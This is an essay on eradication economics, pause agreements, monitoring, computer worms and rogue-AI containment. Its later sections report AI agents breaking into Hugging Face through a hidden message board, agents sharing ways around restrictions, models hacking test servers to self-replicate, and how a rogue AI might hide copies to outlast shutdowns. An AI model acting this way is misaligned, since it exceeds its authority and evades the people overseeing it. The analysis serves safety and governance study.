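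| Who eliminates the disease | Ordinary case (A, B) | B is hard to clear (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| Only B | 0, −4 | 0, −15 |
| Both | 6, 6 | 6, −5 |

In the ordinary case, each state will finish the job if it is confident that the other will, and won't start if it isn't. Barrett calls this a coordination game, in which the states need little more than assurance that the other will finish. In the last column, B loses 5 by finishing even if A has finished, although the two together would gain 1. A can still get B to finish by paying it between 5 and 6.

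Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows mathematically why the last country with a disease may have the least reason to act. As its neighbours eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so its own people are safer even if it does nothing. WHO cannot punish a government for failing to act, but it can give advice, send help, and publish the names of places that are falling behind.

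### Paying for the last cases

Rich countries had good reason to pay for smallpox eradication. Barrett puts the international cost at about $100 million and the world's savings at about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. Even if it had paid the entire international cost, its savings would have been worth about 50 times as much.

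Yet for the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that in theory free riding should not have been a problem. Barrett's earlier paper suggests that money was short anyway because each donor hoped others would contribute, and because the benefits were spread so widely within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them.

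Governments of affected countries often had more urgent problems. Ethiopia had a mild form of smallpox, and Klepac and colleagues note that famine was a much bigger concern there. By one estimate that Miller and colleagues cite, India's campaign cost about $17 million a year and brought benefits of $150 million a year. But health planners had to pay immediately, from a budget that also had to cover emergencies, while much of the benefit would come later.

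The cost per case rises as a campaign nears its end, because workers have to search almost as widely to find far fewer cases. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) found this for Guinea worm when only 25 human cases remained. A finance minister looking at one year's figures could easily conclude that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

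Polio has reached this stage. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that donors had pledged $4.7 billion of the $6.9 billion that the current strategy needs. It also reports that funding cuts had reduced WHO's emergency workforce by about half in the region that includes Afghanistan and Pakistan. Later in the year, Britain decided to end its direct funding of the global programme, according to *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026).

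More money alone would not get vaccinators into every home. In southern Afghanistan, teams still vaccinate at fixed sites and transit posts while the programme seeks agreement to go from house to house. Teams that wait for parents to bring their children cannot reliably tell which children they have missed. In Pakistan, poliovirus persists in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province where militants have attacked vaccinators and their police guards. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the global count at 48 cases in October 2026 and reported a surge in Afghanistan.

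### Why AI gives states more reason to cheat

The strongest economic argument for eradication is that spending on the disease eventually stops. Barrett shows that, when eradication is possible, keeping a disease just above zero forever is never the best policy, because a little more effort would remove the need for vaccination. A ban on superintelligence would not bring this saving, because inspections would have to continue.

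Almost every state is better off without smallpox, and once the rest of the world has eliminated it, the last country can eliminate it too and stop vaccinating. But a government with the only advanced AI might gain great wealth and military power, so the incentive to develop it secretly grows when other states stop.

### The Soviet smallpox weapons programme

The Soviet government found smallpox valuable. It proposed eradicating the disease in 1958 and gave the campaign more than a billion doses of vaccine, while its armed forces were developing the virus as a weapon.

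In 1971 Soviet authorities contained a smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, but did not tell WHO. Ten people caught the disease and three of them died. The first patient had been on a research ship that passed near an island where the military tested biological weapons, and experts still disagree about whether a weapons test caused the outbreak. Western specialists did not publish an account of it until 2002.

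The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet government then expanded its weapons work behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that the military aimed to keep 20 tonnes of smallpox ready for use, a figure outsiders have never confirmed.

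Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials used what he told them to press for visits, which began in January 1991. At Vector, the laboratory in Siberia, an employee told a British inspector that staff were working with smallpox, although the only authorised Soviet collection was then in Moscow. The managers denied it. Alibek defected in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had broken the convention.

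The Soviet government broke the treaty for about 17 years, and the first high-level defector came forward only after 14 years. Eradication had also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and fewer people were immune each year. In a narrow military sense, it was therefore consistent for the Soviet government to support the campaign publicly while secretly keeping the virus.

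### How long could monitoring deter a secret AI project?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country gets 1 unit of value from surviving and a share of another 4 units from controlling the technology. They divide control equally unless one secretly breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all of this value is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances, and 40 per cent if both do. Each country loses 0.8 units by developing AI and 0.2 by pausing.

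If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one cheats and gets away with it, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The full set of payoffs, with the leader's first, is:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances alone cannot solve it.

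Monitoring helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the other country to restart its own programme, in which case both countries get 1.0. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats can expect *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying, which yields 2.5, once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Gan takes the time available, or response window, to be how long a cheating follower needs to overtake the paused leader. At the start of the pause this is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. At first the follower makes about 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up.

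Even if both countries obey the pause, the time a follower would need to overtake the leader by cheating shrinks, because both keep adding chips while neither improves its AI. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that started cheating after two years would therefore work much faster than one that cheated from the first day, and would need only 5.7 months to overtake the leader.

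Monitors then have to find violations faster, which costs more. If they make an average of *m* discoveries a month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

To keep this at 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × *m*. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between the 2.5 it gets from a pause and the 1.0 it gets from a race.

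| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The break-even point comes at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. By month 24 the payoff is below 1.0, so both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

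Cooperation lasts longer, to month 25.5, if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and monitors verify it, because the pause is then safer and so worth more. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The example ends there because a country that began cheating any later could not overtake the other before the 36-month pause ended. But if the leader needs a month to restart after cheating is discovered, cooperation lasts only to month 14.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

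### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions?

Nearly all the numbers in Gan's model are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs, the chances of catastrophe in the game and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Gan also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The model's dates are not forecasts, but they help show what makes an agreement last longer.

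In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a means of coercion.

In another respect, the model is too favourable to monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, monitors would need to make about six times as many discoveries a month from the start. That would cost each country 5.2, but neither would pay more than 1.5. People who think even one secret superintelligence would be unacceptable would have to persuade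 governments to value the pause much more highly than the governments in Gan's model do.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples. A longer pause would not change the break-even point of 18.9 months, which depends on how quickly a cheating state could overtake.

Gan's main example may also be too optimistic for Plan A, under which the United States and China would train stronger systems at the same pace before pausing. Gan has a separate calculation for equals. Suppose that a secret project becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would bring at the start. After *d* months of pause, the window is then

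*w* = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

This gives 12 months at the start, 3.9 months after two years and about 16 days after five years. At five years, deterring a cheat would cost roughly 13 times as much as either country would pay.

However, the window shrinks only because anyone who cheats later has more computing power. If inspectors registered every new chip and kept it out of secret projects, a hidden stock would not grow during the pause. The window might then stay roughly constant if the countries also limited research. Better methods would help a secret project as much as extra chips would. A pause as long as Plan A's would therefore depend heavily on control of new chips. Gan also suggests demanding faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart.

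### Inspection and espionage

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because a state has to show that it is complying by revealing things that an enemy could use against it in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to AI.

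Monitoring is most likely to expose legitimate secrets when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have one purpose, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who look closely enough to tell which may also learn a company's trade secrets. A data centre's size and power supply are visible from outside, like a silo's, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Records that prove the data centre ran no forbidden training could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

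Even a health campaign can be suspected of spying. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover while it tried to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living there. The following year, militant commanders in Waziristan banned polio vaccination, partly to protest American drone strikes and partly because they said vaccinators could be spies.

Daley expects the conflict over access to be self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. AI could make this worse, because better analysis can extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a state handed them over.

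One partial answer from arms control is to ban only what outsiders can check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. An AI treaty could likewise cover only large data centres. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on, but it would not cover small clusters or secret research.

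Inspectors can also check compliance while learning little else. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates. Daley wants a similar system for AI, in which equipment would reveal only whether a country was complying, and the inspected country could verify what information had left the site. Researchers have reduced information leakage in a few narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such a system would work against a hostile state.

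Joint testing before formal negotiations could help establish what the monitoring equipment detects and what sensitive information it reveals. An international group of scientists did this kind of testing for the monitoring of nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 treaty banning all such tests. But the group's work took two decades. Daley thinks a similar effort for AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, and expects all these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

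A less ambitious agreement might need less access. Daley discusses one in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but not stop them. Each country would get warning of the other's progress and give up less than if it had to stop its own runs. This may appeal to governments that expect any lead to be brief, but it would not keep superintelligence from being built.

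### Would governments that fear AI still cheat?

Some supporters of a pause expect little cheating, because they think a government would sign only if it was afraid of AI, and then it would not want a secret project either. Under Gan's payoffs, with the other numbers unchanged, a government would not gain from cheating, even without monitoring, if it believed that its own secret project had more than a 34 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

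A government could fear AI in general and still trust its own scientists to handle it. It might also think that the treaty's limit included a wide safety margin, so that going slightly over would be safe and give it an advantage. The Soviet government knew how terrible smallpox was and still prepared to use it as a weapon. Cheating is not inevitable, since governments sometimes keep promises they could gain by breaking, but a rival would want better evidence of compliance than a government's stated fears.

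Governments that fear a race also find it harder to punish cheating. In Gan's game, each country deters the other from cheating by threatening to restart its own programme. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than join the race, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and at the usual cost of monitoring, cooperation ends at month 10.4. Governments this afraid would need a punishment they could carry out without restarting AI development, such as sanctions or sabotage of the secret project's chips.

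## Can software that spreads by itself be eradicated?

Computer worms are the closest precedent for a rogue AI that copies itself. A worm is a program that enters a computer through a security flaw or a weak password, installs itself, and uses that computer to reach others. Unlike health workers, defenders can often count infections automatically and send out a cure over the internet. Even so, Conficker and Mozi, two of the largest worms, stayed active for years after people stopped directing them.

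### The campaign against Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later somebody released Conficker, a worm that used the flaw to spread to computers without the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. By then a new version of the worm was also spreading through USB sticks. Conficker blocked Windows updates and the websites of security companies, which made it harder to remove.

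The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines controlled remotely by an outsider. Every day they checked 250 new internet addresses for instructions. Conficker's author needed to register only one of these, while defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009 Microsoft, anti-virus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. A few mistakes let the worm's author update nearly a million computers. The new version tried 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange for registries in more than 100 countries to block them.

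The group largely succeeded in cutting the author off. Some computers received a program that sold fake anti-virus software, and close to a million people bought it. But the attack that experts had feared, on the internet itself, never came. The group's members considered the clean-up their biggest failure, because millions of computers still had the worm.

Defenders had pointed the blocked addresses at their own servers, so infected computers contacted those servers every day. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of records of these contacts to compare the clean-up in 62 countries. Infections typically peaked in late 2010. After that, the botnet shrank by 37 per cent a year in the median country, by about 23 per cent in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the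 worm. If infections kept falling by 37 per cent a year, it would take about 30 years for a million to fall below one.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up this work by telling internet providers which customers had infected computers and offering free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker spread, how many computers it reached or how fast it declined. Some providers may have decided that removing a worm nobody controlled was not worth the expense. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it could infect, which suggests that its victims were slower than most people to replace their computers.

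Leaving the harmless Conficker worm in place was a mistake, because its presence showed that a computer was open to other attacks. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. Conficker also lasted longer than expected. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that, years after the peak, one security company's detections were steady at more than 20,000 a month.

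### Emotet came back and Mozi never left

Police at first had a more complete success against Emotet, a botnet that grew by sending infected spam. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over at least 700 of its servers, according to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021). ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports that investigators identified about 1.6 million infected computers and that Ukrainian police arrested two people. On 25 April the authorities remotely uninstalled Emotet from infected computers. This effectively wiped out the botnet, but it was running again by November, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Acronis' *Emotet reappears on the back of TrickBot* (2021) attributes the return to help from another botnet. The police had removed the infections, but they had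 not caught everyone who could start new ones or shut down the other criminal networks that could help spread them.

The Mozi worm, by contrast, survives without any known operator. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which store the worm and pass it on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 an unknown party sent an update that disabled Mozi on the devices that received it, and many people considered the botnet finished. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in 2022.

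Half of the tracked infections with the Mozi worm lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the total stayed fairly steady. Each infection must therefore have caused about one more on average, giving a reproduction number close to 1. The worm spread through security flaws that were at least three years old. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, possibly because people had connected old, unpatched devices. A campaign against Mozi would have to stop vulnerable devices from going online as well as clean the infected ones.

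### Why a few well-connected machines matter

The usual goal of pushing the reproduction number below 1 can be very hard to reach in a network where a few machines have far more connections than the rest. These machines are more likely to catch an infection and can then pass it to many more machines.

Let *k* be the number of connections a machine has. Let λ be the rate at which an infected machine infects each neighbour, divided by the rate at which infected machines recover. In the standard approximation, an infection can persist only if

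λ > average of *k* / average of *k*²

If every machine has 10 connections, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If instead one machine in 1,000 is a hub with 5,005 connections and all the others have five, the average is still 10, but the average of *k*² rises to about 25,000, so the threshold falls to about 0.0004. An infection could survive in this second network even if it spread 250 times more slowly than it would need to in the first.

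In a scale-free network, the largest hubs keep getting bigger as the network grows, so the average of *k*² grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) that infections in such a network can persist however slowly they spread. They proposed this as a reason computer viruses last so long. Any real network is finite and so has some threshold, though it may be too low to help. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a follow-up paper, adds that slow-spreading infections would survive in only a tiny share of machines. A campaign might therefore reduce an infection to almost nothing and still be unable to eradicate it.

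Protecting the hubs works much better than protecting machines at random. In the example, protecting half of all machines at random would roughly halve the spread, which might not change whether the infection survives. Protecting only the hubs, one machine in 1,000, would raise the threshold several hundredfold. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of the field, cites a model in which immunising 20 per cent of the hubs was enough to prevent an outbreak.

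Mozi has hubs too. Mohammed and colleagues found that 83 devices, 0.02 per cent of those they saw, appeared in the contact lists of 71 per cent of the others. Removing those 83 could break up the network that carries the botnet's instructions. It would probably do less to stop new infections, because Mozi finds its victims by scanning the internet, not through its contact lists. Defenders need to know which connections a threat uses before they decide which machines are hubs.

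### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities they would need to escape human control. Escape would require using several abilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory, which the report called "beyond current systems". Its data on replication came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old. The models performed well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but less consistently on other replication tasks.

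Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process at once. They told models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. In the table, an attempt is successful if the copy answered questions. The rates in the last column are lower because they count refusals as failures.

| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
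|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open model instead. The Qwen model copied itself, and in one run it spread from its starting machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the researchers stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

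The servers in these tests were much easier to break into than most real ones. The researchers built each with one simple flaw and no other defences, and told the model where to find it. A copy also needs a server with a suitable AI chip, and few servers that outsiders can reach have one. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

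The reproduction number depends both on success rates like these and on how many attempts a copy can make before someone removes it. One larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts at the third step of a chain, not counting refusals. At that rate a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself, compared with three at a success rate of 33 per cent. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so the supply of suitable targets may limit the spread more than time does.

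Other assessments published this year are more cautious than these results, partly because they use older evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, still considers current systems unable to cause a full loss of control, but bases that judgement on the International AI Safety Report. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), from October, calls loss of control "weakly plausible" but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Claude Opus 4 was the only model in the table released by then. A model that can replicate also won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

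If a self-copying AI did spread, some of its differences from a worm would help defenders and others would help the AI. Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas even the smaller Qwen models in these tests ran on a data-centre chip. Defenders would therefore have far fewer machines to search, though models are becoming able to run on cheaper hardware. But a single Microsoft patch fixed the flaw Conficker first used to spread, while an AI could look for a different flaw in each machine.

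### Behaviour that spread between agents

Something dangerous can spread among AI agents even if they do not copy themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had set up an unauthorised message board, where they shared discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinated their attacks. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

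*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) discusses how so many agents came to use the same board. The agents may have shared its location through a channel nobody had noticed, received a common clue in their tasks, or found it independently. The available evidence does not show which. In a separate episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, some of which shared answers and ways around restrictions.

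These incidents are good evidence that a forbidden strategy can reach hundreds of agents, but not that AI can maintain a growing population outside its developer's control. OpenAI had started the agents itself, and no published account reports a self-sustaining population of copies. One post on the message board could spread the strategy to every agent that read it, so closing such a board early could do more to stop the spread than correcting agents one by one.

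### An epidemic model with missing numbers

Wu and colleagues treat this kind of spread as an epidemic among sessions, meaning separate runs of an AI agent. A session can go wrong on its own, much as a mutation arises, or it can adopt a bad plan from another session. It recovers when it corrects itself or when someone stops it. If *c* is the average number of other sessions that receive the plan from one rogue session before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that each adopts it, then

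R₀ = *c* × *q*

The researchers tested the susceptibility of four AI models in 20 simulated jobs, such as responding to a security incident or checking a software release. When the models did these jobs normally, they took a harmful action in 0 to 5 per cent of runs. When they were given a record of work in which another AI had already begun the harmful action, and told to continue, they carried it out in 40 to 95 per cent of runs. When they were asked directly for the same action, the rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower than when they continued another AI's work.

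If these rates held in practice, a rogue session would need to reach an average of 2.5 others to start a growing outbreak among the most resistant of the four models, and just over one among the least resistant. But the tests do not measure *q* exactly. They counted only harmful actions that a model carried out, and did not check whether it would pass the plan on. The researchers also used a model with weakened safety training to write the records, so messages between real agents might be less persuasive. Each model did each job once under each condition, so a different result in a single run would change a rate by 5 percentage points.

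Nobody has measured the model's other values: how often sessions go wrong by themselves, how many others they reach, and how quickly they recover. Wu and colleagues found that one widely used testing tool let supposedly separate runs exchange information by default, and that disconnecting the receiving run's network stopped this. The finding proves that a route existed but doesn't show whether agents would use it. Developers could measure the missing values by recording messages and corrections in large groups of agents.

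Clearing up an outbreak like this should be easier than removing copies of a model, because the bad plan is in the text a session is working from and the model's weights stay the same. Ending the affected sessions and deleting their shared files would remove the plan. But a recovered session has no lasting immunity, and a forgotten file could restart the outbreak months later.

### A critical number of agents

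Some animal populations die out once they become too small, even when the environment could support more of them. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If members of a species depend strongly enough on one another, the population has a critical size below which it declines and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

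*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) argues that AI agents could have a similar threshold. It models a group of agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. If each agent works alone, the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because a group of 1,000 gains and loses ten times as many agents as a group of 100. But if the agents cooperate, a larger group is more likely to grow.

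Suppose that the group makes one joint attempt in each round. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and in every round the group loses a share μ of its members because someone shuts them down or they run out of computing power. If *p*(*N*) is the chance that *N* agents succeed together, the group grows when

κ × *p*(*N*) > μ

The success rate has to exceed μ/κ, where μ is the share of the group lost each round and κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent. If the group loses 10 per cent of its members each round, and a success adds one agent for every two in the group, the agents must succeed more than 20 per cent of the time.

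Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by a fixed proportion, which is 2.4 per cent in their example. If 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, 32 would succeed about 12 per cent of the time, and about 463 would be needed to reach 20 per cent. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that a group of 1,000 of the same agents would shrink too.

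The threshold depends heavily on how fast defenders remove agents. In the table, only the share lost in each round differs from the example.

| Agents lost per round | Success rate needed to grow | Critical number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 115 |
| 10% | 20% | 463 |
| 12% | 24% | about 2,000 |
| 15% | 30% | about 21,000 |
| 20% | 40% | about 1.7 million |

This would make a clean-up easier. Smallpox workers had to find every chain of infection, but defenders who pushed a group of agents below its critical number could let the rest die out. They would still have to keep up the pressure. With 10 per cent lost per round, a group of 400 would shrink by only about 0.2 per cent a round, while a group of 16 would shrink by 5 per cent, so defenders would do better to push the group far below the threshold than to stop just under it.

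The model assumes that defenders remove the same share of a small group as of a large one, but the survivors of a clean-up might be the hardest agents to find. In the example, if the loss rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent once only 16 agents remained, those 16 would stop declining. The critical number would also fall if agents became more capable or better at working together. It would drop from 463 to 86 if each doubling of the group cut the chance of failure by about 4.7 per cent instead of 2.4.

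The model also counts only running agents. A population could fall to zero while a copy of the weights remained on a disk. If the critical number was 463, starting one agent from that copy would not restart growth, but starting 500 at once would.

Nobody has measured the critical number for real agents or observed a population exceed it. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for experiments, not a forecast. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks go only up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to increase group size gradually in secure conditions, measure how success rises, and repeat the tests for each new model.

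### Which response could remove every copy?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between containing a rogue AI and neutralising it. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off the data centres, networks or electricity it needs. Neutralisation removes the AI so that people can safely turn them back on. The Conficker Working Group contained the botnet but never neutralised it.

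Gruetzemacher ranks containment measures by how much disruption they would cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. If those fail, governments could shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. As a last resort, they could cut off electricity and halt industrial production, which would disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people.

A 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, summarised by Gruetzemacher, examined several technical options for stopping a rogue AI. One is a "hunter-killer" AI that would search computers for the rogue AI and delete it. Another is "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Governments could also shut down the internet worldwide, or explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. The ratings in this table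 are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these measures on a rogue AI.

| Response | Could it remove every copy? | Main cost | How would anyone know it had worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down one data centre | Only if no copy has left | Lost business | Reliable records of everything sent out |
| Hunter-killer AI | Only on computers it can enter | It might escape control too | People would have to check its results independently |
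| Digital vermin | No, they only compete with it | Slower computers for everyone, and another clean-up | They might expose active copies but not stored ones |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | No, it stops copies from spreading | Severe economic damage | They could not know until they reconnected |
| Power cuts or electromagnetic pulse | No, files could survive on intact disks | Possibly mass deaths | They could not know until the power returned |
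| Replace computing and network hardware | Nearly, if they replaced all of it | Probably the most expensive to carry out | A complete count of old devices and storage |

The hunter-killer AI is the only option in the table that aims to find and delete copies across many computers while society keeps running. Gruetzemacher warns that, to be effective, it would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. If it could also copy itself, it might start a new outbreak, as the live polio vaccine did. Vermeer was unsure whether digital vermin could compete with a capable rogue AI.

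Shutting down the computers in an area could stop every running copy of a rogue AI there, but stored copies would remain, and the shutdown would also disable any AI systems that defenders were using to search. The rogue AI might prepare by hiding copies on home devices, with a small program to restart them when the news suggested that restrictions were ending. Gruetzemacher notes that governments could instead keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, but considers either unlikely unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

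Checking whether a campaign had worked would be harder for a rogue AI than it was for Conficker. Computers infected with Conficker contacted the defenders' servers every day, so researchers could count them and track the decline. A rogue AI would not have to contact anyone, so years without a sighting would be weak evidence that it was gone, as were years without a detected polio case in Borno. Defenders could plant harmless copies of a model to test their searches, much as fruit fly researchers release marked flies.

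A fast response would avoid most of these problems. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up spare copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder. If the number of copies doubled every day, one escaped copy would become about 1,000 in that time. Switches that automatically disconnected a data centre at the first sign of an escape could act within minutes. An occasional false alarm at one site would cost far less than searching the world's computers.

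## How reliable must monitoring be to work for decades?

An AI monitoring regime with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would probably seem reliable to the people running it. Over 50 years, it would have a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once. Suppose that failure means a forbidden project getting past the monitors, and that the chance of this is *h* every year. The chance of at least one failure in *T* years is then

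1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

| Chance of failure each year | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of 50 years without a failure would need *h* to be about 0.2 per cent.

Nobody could confirm a yearly failure rate as low as 0.2 per cent just by waiting, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 1,500 years without a failure. The screwworm barrier in Panama went 16 years without one, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a yearly failure rate as high as 17 per cent.

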